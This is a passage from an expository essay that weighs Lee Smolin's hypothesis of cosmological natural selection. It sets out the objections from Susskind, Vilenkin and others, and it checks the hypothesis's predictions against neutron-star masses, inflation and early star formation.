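where $H(B|C)$ is the information in $B$ that nobody could work out from $C$, $A$ is the area of the boundary between them, $G$ is Newton's constant and $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$. The right-hand side is the most information that the boundary can support. If gravity is also strong enough to trap light there, and certain laws of entropy hold, then at least one light ray comes to an end. Physicists therefore cannot establish a complete bounce while they treat spacetime as a smooth background with quantum corrections. A nearly empty universe can escape the theorem, and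 Kumar does not rule out a bounce in a deeper quantum theory. His warning applies to models of black holes too, because a geometry can look smooth even where the approximations behind it have failed. *Quantum Singularities* (2022) had already found a similar obstruction for a star whose entanglement with its surroundings becomes too great for its surface area.

So there is respectable theoretical support for a bounce of some kind, and much less for a bounce that makes a universe.

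### Would the offspring inherit anything?

Leonard Susskind, one of the founders of string theory, agrees with Smolin that universes reproduce and that their parameters vary. In *Cosmic Natural Selection*, a short 2004 paper, he gave three reasons to doubt that universes born in black holes would resemble their parents.

Susskind begins with string theory's landscape, which physicists picture as mountainous terrain. Each valley represents a possible universe with its own particle physics, and the height of the valley floor represents that universe's cosmological constant. There are so many valleys that some have floors at almost exactly the same height, but these need not be adjacent. High mountains separate neighbouring valleys, and Susskind sees no reason for their floors to be at similar heights.

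This is a serious problem. The cosmological constant in our universe is about 10<sup>−120</sup> of the Planck density, the density at which quantum gravity should dominate. Galaxies cannot form if the constant is more than about a hundred times larger. Suppose that a move to a neighbouring valley can raise it to anything up to a millionth of the Planck density, with all values equally likely. Then only about one offspring in 10<sup>112</sup> would have galaxies, and a universe with 10<sup>18</sup> black holes would almost certainly have no fertile offspring.

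Susskind's second reason is that the bounce happens at about the Planck density. He compares it to rolling a bowling ball to the top of a very high mountain and expecting it to roll down into the one valley, out of 10<sup>120</sup>, that has almost the same energy as the valley it started from.

Susskind and Smolin debated these points on the website Edge in *Smolin vs. Susskind* (2004). Smolin said that he did not share Susskind's intuitions about the landscape and that nobody had done calculations detailed enough to decide. He added that if Susskind was right, CNS and string theory could not both be true. Smolin's point about the missing calculations is fair, but CNS assumes that parameters change only slightly between parent and offspring, and the lack of calculations does not support that assumption. The bounce models offer little help because they typically treat the constants as fixed.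 Offspring would then inherit their parent's parameters exactly, leaving no variation for selection to act on. In 2004 Smolin could cite one study of a bouncing universe that supported a change of parameters.

The third objection, made by Susskind, is that an offspring universe can inherit no information from its parent if the black hole's radiation carries it all back out. Stephen Hawking had argued in the 1970s that the radiation carries no record of what fell in, so the record vanishes once the black hole has evaporated. That loss contradicts quantum theory. Susskind and Gerard 't Hooft held that the radiation must carry out all the information, and Hawking conceded in July 2004. Susskind's objection relied on a proposal by Gary Horowitz and Juan Maldacena in which matter at the singularity always ends in one particular quantum state, whatever fell in.

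Smolin answered in the Edge debate that Hawking's puzzle was about a black hole that evaporates and leaves only the original universe. After a bounce there are two regions, and information that passes into the new one still exists, though observers in the old one cannot reach it. This is consistent with quantum theory. He also pointed out that string theorists had explained the entropy only of very unusual black holes, with nearly the greatest possible charge or spin. He said Horowitz and Maldacena had assumed, not proved, that information comes back out. Maldacena had told him by email that their proposal would be false if black holes bounce into a second large region.

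Later work has strengthened Susskind's premise. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington and, independently, Ahmed Almheiri and colleagues calculated that the entropy of a black hole's radiation rises and then falls, as it should if information comes out. Late in the evaporation, the radiation encodes much of the black hole's interior, which makes it harder to treat an offspring universe as a separate store of information. But these calculations do not follow the matter to the singularity, so they do not exclude a bounce. The Planck-star scenario would also preserve information, since it returns everything through the white hole.

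Even so, Susskind's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Quantum theory forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so a full record of the infalling matter cannot exist both in the radiation and in an offspring universe. But the electron's mass is the same everywhere in the parent universe, and an offspring could share it without taking any information from the outside. To prevent this, Susskind needs something as strong as Horowitz and Maldacena's single final state, a mechanism they acknowledged was speculative. His objections from the landscape are more damaging, because they would apply even if information passed freely through the bounce.

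### Eternal inflation and the anthropic alternative

Even if black holes leave offspring like their parents, they might be a minor source of universes, because eternal inflation could produce far more. If inflation merely doubles the number of universes every 10<sup>−37</sup> seconds, an interval taken from Guth, the number doubles more than 10<sup>51</sup> times in the ten million years that a massive star takes to form a black hole. Leaving 10<sup>18</sup> offspring through black holes is equivalent to about 60 doublings.

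Susskind argues that Smolin's logic would then give a false prediction. The regions that inflate fastest would dominate the population, so we should expect to find the largest possible cosmological constant, but ours is tiny. In the Edge debate, he imagines Kafka's Gregor Samsa waking up and deciding that he must be a bacterium because bacteria outnumber everything else. Samsa's inference fails because anyone who can ask what they are is already an exception.

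Smolin first replies that eternal inflation may not happen. Nobody can observe it, and some models of inflation fit the data without it, whereas black holes certainly exist. Susskind calls this comparison "a bit disingenuous", because the end of a collapse is what physicists understand least, while eternal inflation requires only established theories of gravity and quantum tunnelling. Susskind is right that the existence of black holes is not evidence that they produce new universes.

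In 2006 Smolin gave a different reply, which allows both processes to occur. He considers only universes with more than some very large number of black-hole bounces in their ancestry, and assumes that ours is typical of them. Selection has shaped this group whatever eternal inflation produces elsewhere, so the local-maximum prediction still holds within it. Smolin says this adds no new assumption, because CNS already supposed a long line of black-hole ancestors. He also notes that believers in eternal inflation must pick out a special group too, because most of the universes it produces are nothing like ours.

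The reply saves the prediction but weakens the explanation. Suppose that for every habitable universe with a long black-hole ancestry, eternal inflation directly produces a million habitable ones with none. Our existence would then give us no reason to think that we belong to the rare group. Smolin criticises anthropic reasoning for letting people choose the group of which we are supposed to be typical, but here he chooses one himself. Evidence could still justify his choice. Finding that our parameters are at a local maximum for black-hole production would favour a black-hole ancestry, because few directly produced universes would have this property.

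Without such evidence, someone who accepts eternal inflation will probably turn to the anthropic principle, whose best result is Weinberg's bound on the cosmological constant. As a universe expands, its matter thins out, but the energy density of empty space, which the constant represents, stays the same. While matter dominates, slightly denser regions attract more matter and grow into galaxies. Once the cosmological constant dominates, the expansion accelerates and this growth stops. Smolin puts the upper limit, with the other parameters fixed, at about 200 times the present density of matter, or roughly a hundred times the measured value of the constant. A constant at that limit would have overtaken matter when the universe was about a sixth of its present size.

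Smolin is right that the inference in Weinberg's argument depends on galaxies and not on observers. But we can infer from the existence of galaxies only that the cosmological constant is small, and Weinberg wanted to explain why it is small.

Susskind replies that Weinberg's important claim was a different one: if the anthropic principle is the only reason the constant is small, it should not be very much smaller than galaxies require. Most physicists at the time expected it to be exactly zero, and a zero would have counted against him. Alexander Vilenkin made a similar prediction in 1994, four years before astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. Vilenkin, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, used the fact that galaxies stop growing when the universe has still to expand by a factor of about

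$$(1-\Omega_\Lambda)^{-1/3}$$

to reach its present size, where $\Omega_\Lambda$ is the constant's present share of the total energy density. If galaxies need to keep growing until the universe is half its present size, the share can be at most about 0.9, and he expected the true value to be comparable. It is about 0.7. The same paper predicted that defects left over from the early universe had seeded the galaxies, and observations of the cosmic microwave background later ruled them out as the main cause.

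These predictions do depend on observers, because they assume that we are typical ones. They also remain open to Smolin's objection that the result changes if the early ripples in density vary too. The strength of the ripples depends on the physics of inflation, so it is hard to see why it would stay fixed while the cosmological constant varied. Weinberg's success is evidence for the anthropic principle, but nobody can say how strong that evidence is without knowing what varies across the multiverse.

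### Counting universes

Smolin measures a universe's fitness by the number of black holes it produces, but black holes can merge. Susskind supposes that every star we can observe eventually becomes a black hole, which makes about 10<sup>22</sup>. If those in each galaxy then merge into a single one at the centre, only about 10<sup>11</sup> remain. The strict definition of a black hole depends on the whole future of spacetime, so black holes that will merge count as one, and the smaller number is correct. Carr raised the extreme case of a universe that recollapses and merges all its black holes.

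CNS can avoid this difficulty by counting bounces. A star's collapse takes a fraction of a second by a clock falling with the matter, so each black hole would have produced its offspring long before it merged with another. But as Vaas pointed out, nobody knows whether a merger would affect existing offspring or create more.

The number of offspring per black hole matters more. Smolin assumed one, but he accepts that CNS would be easy to disprove if the number grew at least in proportion to the black hole's mass. A giant galaxy's central black hole can have more mass than all of a galaxy's stellar black holes combined, which was estimated earlier at 100 million solar masses. If larger black holes had that many more offspring, selection would favour universes that put as much matter as possible into giant black holes, and it is far from clear that carbon or supernovae would help with that.

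John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, and Nicholas Beale raised an objection about time in *Questions of Truth* (2009). They argue that Smolin cannot impose one consistent time on the whole multiverse, because short-lived universes with few offspring would then outnumber long-lived universes with many. Suppose that one kind of universe leaves 10 offspring after one unit of time, and another leaves 1,000 after ten units. Counting only the newest generation, and starting with one of each, the result depends on how we compare them:

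| Comparison | Fast kind | Prolific kind |
|---|---|---|
| After ten units of time | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| After ten generations | 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |

With a common clock, what matters is the growth rate. If a universe leaves $F$ offspring after a time $T$, this is

$$r = \frac{\ln F}{T}$$

or 2.3 for the fast kind and 0.7 for the prolific kind. Selection would then favour making black holes early as well as in large numbers, and a universe like ours, which makes them over billions of years, might do badly. Universes that leave a single descendant would still not take over, however short their lives, because their growth rate is zero.

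Smolin's formulation updates the population one generation at a time, so it doesn't need a common clock. This is consistent, and relativity provides no obvious way to synchronise clocks in universes on opposite sides of a horizon. But counting by generation is still a choice that determines which kind of universe is typical. Smolin's later view that time is real and that laws change within it makes this choice harder to defend, because if all universes shared a time, how fast they reproduce would matter. Eternal inflation has the same problem. Vilenkin acknowledged that his results depended on the time variable he used to cut off an infinite population.

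Vaas also questions whether Smolin's process is natural selection. In Darwin's theory, organisms compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support. Smolin's universes share no environment and never run out of room. Vaas therefore thinks the biological term is misleading, though he does not regard this as an objection to the hypothesis itself.

As in the toy example, the prolific kind can take over without competition. Competition for limited resources can make less successful organisms die out, but in CNS the less successful universes all remain, and their number may even keep growing, so selection can only reduce their share of the population. If the population is infinite, that share has no definite value until someone chooses an order in which to count the universes. Biologists don't have this problem because the populations they study are finite.

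## Are our constants tuned for making black holes?

Smolin proposed three kinds of observation that could refute the local-maximum prediction. They concern the masses of neutron stars, the physics of inflation and the formation of the first stars. He considered the neutron-star test the strongest, because a single measurement could settle it.

### Why one heavy neutron star might be enough

The test relies on work by the nuclear physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown. In the conventional picture, most of the electrons and protons in a collapsing core combine into neutrons, whose pressure stops the collapse. Bethe and Brown argued that the core also fills with negatively charged kaons, particles that contain a strange quark. A kaon normally weighs about a thousand times as much as an electron. As the core gets denser, the kaon's effective mass drops, while electrons are forced into higher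 energies because no two of them can share a state. At some density, it takes less energy to balance the protons' charge with kaons, which can all share the lowest state. The kaons then form a condensate that adds very little pressure, so the star collapses into a black hole at a lower mass.

A lighter strange quark makes a lighter kaon. Smolin (1997), in *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories*, argued that the strange quark therefore has a critical mass, below which kaons condense in neutron stars and the stars' upper mass limit is about 1.5 solar masses. Without the condensate, the limit is almost certainly more than 2 solar masses. Bethe and Brown calculated that our strange quark is below the critical mass. Smolin thought they might be wrong about that, but he was reasonably sure that a critical mass exists, because their approximations improve as the quark gets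 lighter.

If astronomers find a neutron star too heavy to contain a condensate, our strange quark must be above the critical mass. Making it lighter would lower the upper mass limit for neutron stars and turn some of them into black holes, while hardly affecting chemistry or star formation. A universe with a lighter strange quark would then have more black holes than ours, so the prediction would be false.

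A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. In a standard distribution of stellar masses, the number of stars born with more than a mass $M$ is proportional to $M^{-1.35}$. If stars above 25 solar masses become black holes, and a lower limit for neutron stars reduces that threshold to 20, the number of black holes rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{25}{20}\right)^{1.35} \approx 1.35$$

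or 35 percent. These thresholds are only illustrative. In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, Joseph Bramante and Nirmal Raj suggest that the real gain might be negligible. Astronomers have found few compact objects between 2 and 5 solar masses in X-ray binaries, and if supernovae rarely leave remnants in that range, moving the limit within it makes little difference.

### What neutron stars weigh

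Smolin's threshold has changed. In 1997 he wrote that a neutron star of 2.5 solar masses would cleanly refute CNS, and that anything above 1.5 would be troubling for someone who fully trusted Bethe and Brown. All the well-measured neutron stars were then below 1.5. In 2006 he predicted an upper mass limit of about 1.6.

In 2010 astronomers reported that the pulsar J1614−2230, a neutron star detected by its regular pulses, had a mass of 1.97 solar masses. Two years later Smolin raised the predicted limit for neutron stars to 2 solar masses, because theorists had found that stars with kaon condensates might reach that mass. He called it disappointing that the new star could not count as a falsification. Less precise measurements suggested that some neutron stars weigh about 2.4 solar masses, and he said that these would contradict CNS if confirmed.

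The main cases now look like this:

| Object | Mass (solar masses) | Earlier estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| J0348+0432 | 1.806 ± 0.037 | 2.01 ± 0.04 | radio timing |
| J1614−2230 | 1.937 ± 0.014 | 1.97 | radio timing |
| J0740+6620 | 2.08 ± 0.07 | | radio timing |
| J0952−0607 | 2.35 ± 0.11 | 2.35 ± 0.17 | optical modelling |

Radio timing is the more reliable method. When a pulsar passes behind its companion, the companion's gravity delays the pulses. Astronomers use the delay to calculate the companion's mass and the tilt of the orbit, and then calculate the pulsar's mass from its motion. This method does not work for "black widows" like J0952−0607, which are pulsars that are evaporating a very light companion. Astronomers instead have to infer the orbit from the faint light of the companion's heated face.

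The 2006 prediction has failed. The mass of the pulsar J1614−2230 exceeds 1.6 solar masses by more than twenty times the measurement error, and Theureau (2026), in *A NICER view of PSR J1614-2230*, obtains the same mass after adding X-ray data.

Evidence from heavy pulsars counts against the 2012 prediction, though J0740+6620 exceeds 2 solar masses by only about its measurement error. The stronger evidence comes from J0952−0607. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, used new images from the Keck telescope to reduce the uncertainty in its mass. Combining it with other heavy pulsars, they conclude with three-sigma confidence that the maximum neutron star mass is above 2.12 solar masses. Radio timing alone gives a bound of 1.93.

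They advise cautious theorists to rely on the radio results. They cite J0348+0432, whose estimated mass fell by a tenth when a measurement from radio timing replaced one that depended on optical spectra. Their own analysis involved some subjective choices in extracting the companion's speed. The black widow B1957+20, which may be one of the stars Smolin had in mind in 2012, once had an estimated mass of 2.40 ± 0.12 solar masses. *Multiwavelength observations of a new black-widow millisecond pulsar PSR J1544-2555* (2025) notes that gamma-ray eclipses have since led to a lower figure.

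No confirmed neutron star has reached the 1997 threshold of 2.5 solar masses. *Discovery of a likely supermassive neutron star in a remarkably wide binary* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unseen object with a best estimate of 2.20 solar masses and a possible range of 1.8 to 2.8, but it could be a light black hole. *Bayesian inferences on covariant density functionals from multimessenger astrophysical data* (2025) lists as similarly ambiguous the object of 2.59 solar masses that merged with a black hole in the event GW190814. *Maximal mass of neutron stars constrained by neutron star observations* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence and favours an upper limit of 2.2 to 2.3 solar masses. If that limit is right, the star that Smolin said would cleanly refute CNS cannot exist, whether or not neutron stars contain kaons.

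### Does a heavy star still rule out kaons?

Newer nuclear models have weakened the link between a neutron star's mass and its contents. In one model from *An Undergraduate Approach to the Quantum Hadrodynamics* (2026), stars with kaon condensates reach 2.18 solar masses, only 0.13 less than stars without them. *S-wave kaon condensation in neutron-star matter within a chiral model framework* (2026) finds that kaons may not condense at all if the core contains hyperons, which are heavier relatives of the neutron that contain strange quarks. Kaons would then condense only at 7.6 times the density of an atomic nucleus, and the heaviest stable star reaches only 6.1 times nuclear density. But *Properties of a kaon-condensed phase in hyperon-mixed matter with three-baryon forces* (2024) finds that kaons and hyperons can coexist in stars as heavy as those observed.

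A star of 2.1 solar masses is therefore compatible with a kaon condensate, and Smolin could raise his limit again. The prediction would still fail, because his argument assumes that the maximum mass of a neutron star drops sharply when the strange quark's mass falls below a critical value, and then stays low. If the maximum falls gradually as the strange quark gets lighter, a slightly lighter quark would produce more black holes even in a universe whose neutron stars already contain kaons.

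In a note to the 1997 paper, repeated as a footnote in 2004, Smolin anticipated one way of explaining away a heavy neutron star. Someone might argue that the strange quark's mass cannot vary by itself, perhaps because changing it would also change the mass difference between neutron and proton, which would disrupt star formation. He replied that one can save almost any hypothesis this way, and that science proceeds by "rejecting hypotheses that are refuted in the absence of special fixes". He would accept the argument only if a fundamental theory with strong experimental support of its own implied it.

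Raising the limit to 2 solar masses was more defensible than that, because the new figure came from nuclear physicists with no stake in CNS. But Smolin adopted it after astronomers had found a neutron star heavier than the old limit. His specific 2006 prediction was wrong, and nuclear physics is now too uncertain for anyone to tell from the measured masses whether a lighter strange quark would mean more black holes.

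### Inflation and primordial black holes

The astrophysicist Joseph Silk argued in 1997 that our universe has about 10,000 times fewer black holes than the greatest possible number. Smolin predicted only a local maximum, so a higher maximum at very different constants would not contradict him. But Silk also described a way to increase the number. Very dense patches in the early universe could have collapsed directly into primordial black holes, and stronger small-scale ripples would have made more of them.

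Smolin replied that this counts against CNS only if some parameter of physics can strengthen the ripples without reducing the number of black holes in another way. In the simplest models of inflation, a single number $\lambda$, which measures how strongly the field that drives inflation interacts with itself, controls both the ripples and the amount of expansion. A larger $\lambda$ makes stronger ripples, but the size of the inflated region is roughly

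$$R \approx e^{\lambda^{-1/2}}$$

Smolin puts $\lambda$ at no more than 10<sup>−11</sup>. Doubling that value would shrink the region by a factor of about 10<sup>40,000</sup>, and no increase in primordial black holes could make up for the lost stars. CNS therefore predicts that inflation has a single parameter of this kind, and that the ripples are about as weak as galaxy formation allows. The observed ripples are about one part in 100,000.

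In 2012 Smolin said that strong departures from a random pattern in the ripples would count against single-parameter inflation. The Planck satellite found no such departures, but its data rule out the textbook model in which the field's energy is proportional to $\lambda$ times the fourth power of its strength. Bramante and Raj also point out that in the models that fit the data and have only one coupling, stronger ripples go with more expansion, not less. A change in the coupling could then give both a larger universe and more primordial black holes, so Smolin's trade-off disappears.

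That would refute CNS if astronomers confirmed such a model, but they have not. The change might also have to be very large. A patch must be tens of percent denser than average to collapse, so ripples of one part in 100,000 would have to become thousands of times stronger on small scales. The looser version of the prediction covers only much smaller changes. The stricter version would still apply if nothing reduced the number of black holes along the way.

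### Stars without carbon

In 1993 Tony Rothman and George Ellis argued that a universe made only of neutrons would produce more black holes than ours. Nuclear reactions heat a star and delay its collapse, and without them a massive object would collapse directly. Smolin answered that massive objects would rarely form there without carbon and oxygen. A gas of neutrons would be especially slow to lose heat.

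The early universe offers a partial test of this reply, because it contained almost no carbon or oxygen. If massive stars formed readily at that time, they don't need carbon to form, and Rothman and Ellis may be right. In 2006 Smolin listed "little early star formation" among the predictions of CNS and noted that astronomers had not seen large numbers of very early supernovae.

The James Webb Space Telescope has since found unexpectedly bright galaxies from less than 500 million years after the big bang. According to Bramante and Raj, none of the proposed explanations relies particularly on carbon or oxygen. Smolin's 1997 paper contains a possible defence. The first few massive stars would have spread carbon, oxygen and dust within a few million years, making it much easier for more stars to form, so a burst of early stars need not mean that carbon was unimportant. In 2025 astronomers detected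 oxygen in a galaxy seen about 300 million years after the big bang, which shows that this enrichment was fast.

A more basic problem is that poor cooling may favour massive stars. The smallest clump of gas that can collapse under its own gravity has a mass proportional to

$$\frac{T^{3/2}}{\rho^{1/2}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the density. Hydrogen molecules can cool gas to about 200 degrees above absolute zero, while carbon monoxide and dust can bring it down to about 10. At the same density, the warmer gas needs clumps about 90 times heavier, and for this reason astronomers expect many of the first stars to have been very massive. Carbon may allow more gas to form stars while reducing the share of them that become black holes. Nobody has shown that the overall effect on the number of black holes is positive, as CNS requires.

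Julian Gough's version of cosmic evolution begins with giant black holes that form directly from gas. He predicted that Webb would find such black holes very early, with galaxies growing quickly around them. Webb has found bright early galaxies and surprisingly massive early black holes, so the results fit his account better than Smolin's. But astronomers had already proposed that giant black holes could form directly from gas, without supposing that universes reproduce. The results also give little support to cosmic selection in general, since one version predicted rapid early growth and another predicted the opposite.

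### Changing the cosmological constant

Vilenkin has argued that the cosmological constant's present value does not maximize the number of black holes either. His earlier argument, which Smolin reported in 2004, was that a smaller constant would let spiral galaxies gather more gas, so they might grow by 10 to 20 percent and form more massive stars. Smolin replied that galaxies would also merge more often, which turns spirals into elliptical galaxies and largely stops massive stars from forming. He conjectured that the present value best balances these two effects, but he did not calculate this.

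Smolin also counts the cosmological constant as a success, because *The Life of the Cosmos* predicted in 1997 that it would be small, shortly before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. His 2012 explanation is that the number of black holes hardly depends on the constant until it becomes large enough to prevent galaxies from forming, so a typical universe should have a value near that limit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the present value strikes the best balance. It also fits our universe poorly, because our constant is only about one percent of the limit. If all values up to the limit were equally common, only about one universe in a hundred would have a constant as small as ours.

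In 2006 Vilenkin, in *On cosmic natural selection*, made a more radical argument. In the far future, almost nothing will remain but the energy of empty space. Quantum theory gives such a universe a tiny temperature, and random fluctuations should occasionally produce a black hole. In Planck units, the rate for a black hole of mass $M$ is roughly

$$\Gamma \sim e^{-M/T}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda}{3}}$$

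where $\Lambda$ is the cosmological constant. Even for the lightest black holes, the rate is no more than about $e^{-10^{61}}$, and the first would take some 10<sup>71</sup> years to appear. But the universe keeps expanding forever, so these black holes eventually outnumber all those made by stars. A larger constant means a higher temperature and an enormously higher rate. Doubling it would multiply the rate by about $e^{3\times10^{60}}$.

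Smolin objected that Vilenkin applies known physics to timescales about 10<sup>60</sup> times longer than any we have observed, and that the cosmological constant might decay long before then. He also objected that most of the black holes would have masses close to the Planck mass, where the approximations behind the formula stop working. Vilenkin had expected doubts about the formula and argued that fluctuations should produce black holes at some rate whatever the details, and would even produce whole stars that could then collapse.

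Smolin also answered with an analogy to biology. In the same far future, fluctuations would produce strands of DNA, nearly all of them outside living cells, but these would not be evidence against Darwin's theory. He argued that just as biologists consider only the DNA that organisms make, cosmologists may consider only universes born from ordinary astrophysical black holes. The analogy is imperfect because a stray strand of DNA leaves no descendants, while a black hole that appears by chance would still produce a universe if every black hole bounces.

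Smolin would have a better defence if all universes shared a common clock. By the time the first of Vilenkin's black holes appeared, universes that reproduce through stars could have gone through about 10<sup>61</sup> generations, and their descendants would dominate the population. But Smolin counts by generation, so late offspring count as much as early ones.

### Replacing the tests

Bramante and Raj want to keep the idea that universes reproduce through black holes, but they concede that if one takes Smolin's three tests at face value, "it could be argued that the hypothesis has been falsified". They think the tests were badly chosen. They argue that changing one parameter to produce more offspring need not make a universe fitter. In an experiment they cite, biologists added eggs to some kestrel nests and removed them from others, and both changes reduced the number of grandchildren.

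The kestrel experiment is a poor argument against one-parameter tests, because it was one itself and the natural number of eggs passed. Extra eggs do harm because the parents have to feed more chicks. But an offspring universe needs nothing from its parent after the bounce, so a parameter change that gives a universe more offspring should also give it more grandchildren.

Bramante and Raj also argue that a change might increase the number of black holes but leave a universe's descendants in a region of parameter space where further changes are disastrous. This can happen in evolution when mutations are large, but Smolin assumes small changes, which make it unlikely.

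In their own version, most black holes come from dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the mass of galaxies. They suppose it consists of particles between ten million and a hundred billion times as heavy as a proton, which occasionally collide with ordinary nuclei. Small stars eventually become helium white dwarfs. Dark matter passing through a white dwarf loses energy in collisions, sinks to the centre and collects in a ball a few hundred metres across. Once the ball is heavy enough, it collapses into a small black hole, which may then swallow the star. After about 10<sup>14</sup> years, more than three quarters of the ordinary matter in galaxies would be in black holes, compared with about one percent if only massive stars produced black holes.

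The last small stars also burn out after about 10<sup>14</sup> years, and starlight accounts for most of the entropy, or disorder, that the universe produces outside horizons. Bramante and Raj propose this match as the new test of CNS and compare it with organisms that reproduce over roughly the span of their active lives.

Underground detectors could find their dark matter, and so could observations of neutron stars that it has heated. But selection does not predict the match in timing. They calculate that particles which collide with nuclei ten thousand times less often would take about 10<sup>16</sup> years to do the same job. The universe would end up with a similar number of black holes, so selection for offspring would not favor particles that act faster. If detectors rule out the proposed particles, a supporter can turn to one of the other variants the paper lists, such as dark matter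 made of primordial black holes.

The new version also no longer explains much of what CNS was meant to explain. If most black holes come from the remnants of small stars, the number of black holes hardly depends on the number of massive stars, the supernovae that trigger their formation, or the upper mass limit of neutron stars. Smolin's explanation of why the universe contains carbon depended on massive stars being the main source of black holes.
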